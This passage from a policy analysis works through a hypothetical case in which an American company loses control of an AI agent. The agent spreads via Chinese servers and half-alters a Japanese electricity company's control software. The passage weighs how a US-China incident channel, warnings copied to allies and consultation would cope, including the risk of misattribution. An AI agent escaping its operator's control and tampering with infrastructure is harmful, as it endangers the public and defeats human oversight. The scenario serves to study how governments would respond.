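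If the warning does go out, Beijing knows that it is dealing with an accident, but Tokyo doesn't, and for thirteen hours it has good reason to suspect a Chinese attack on its power supply. A 2025 Japanese law provides for the country's police and armed forces to disable foreign servers used in serious cyberattacks. If they disabled Chinese servers in response, Chinese officials who had been dealing with an American accident would also face a Japanese intrusion, caused by a misunderstanding that the channel had not prevented.

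A duty to inform affected allies would help less than it seems, because at five o'clock Washington does not know that Japan is affected. Beijing knows by nine, but Bessent has described the channel as a way for each side to warn about its own models, and this model is American. Unless Chinese officials choose to pass on what they have found, Washington may learn about Kyushu from the Japanese.

Requiring Washington to send allies a copy of every warning when it warns Beijing would work much better. Tokyo would then get the warning at five, two hours before the electricity company's report, and would already know a possible cause. Beijing could object that Washington was telling Japan which Chinese servers were vulnerable, and more recipients would mean more leaks. Washington could partly answer this objection by leaving out the server addresses, since the most useful fact for Tokyo is that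 an American company had lost control of an agent, which reveals almost nothing about China.

Consultation would matter if the United States and China had to choose a response. Cutting off the Chinese servers immediately might stop the agent from spreading but leave the electricity company's control software half altered. Japanese engineers might want an hour to switch to manual operation first. At Camp David in August 2023, the United States, Japan and South Korea promised to consult one another quickly about regional threats to their shared interests. Tokyo could invoke that promise only after learning of the incident.

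If the agent reached a South Korean utility instead, Seoul would probably suspect North Korea. In December 2014, hackers stole data from the company that runs South Korea's nuclear power stations. Investigators traced the hackers' connections to Shenyang, China, and blamed North Korea. An accident involving an American agent that came by the same route could start a crisis between the two Koreas, neither of which is part of the incident channel.
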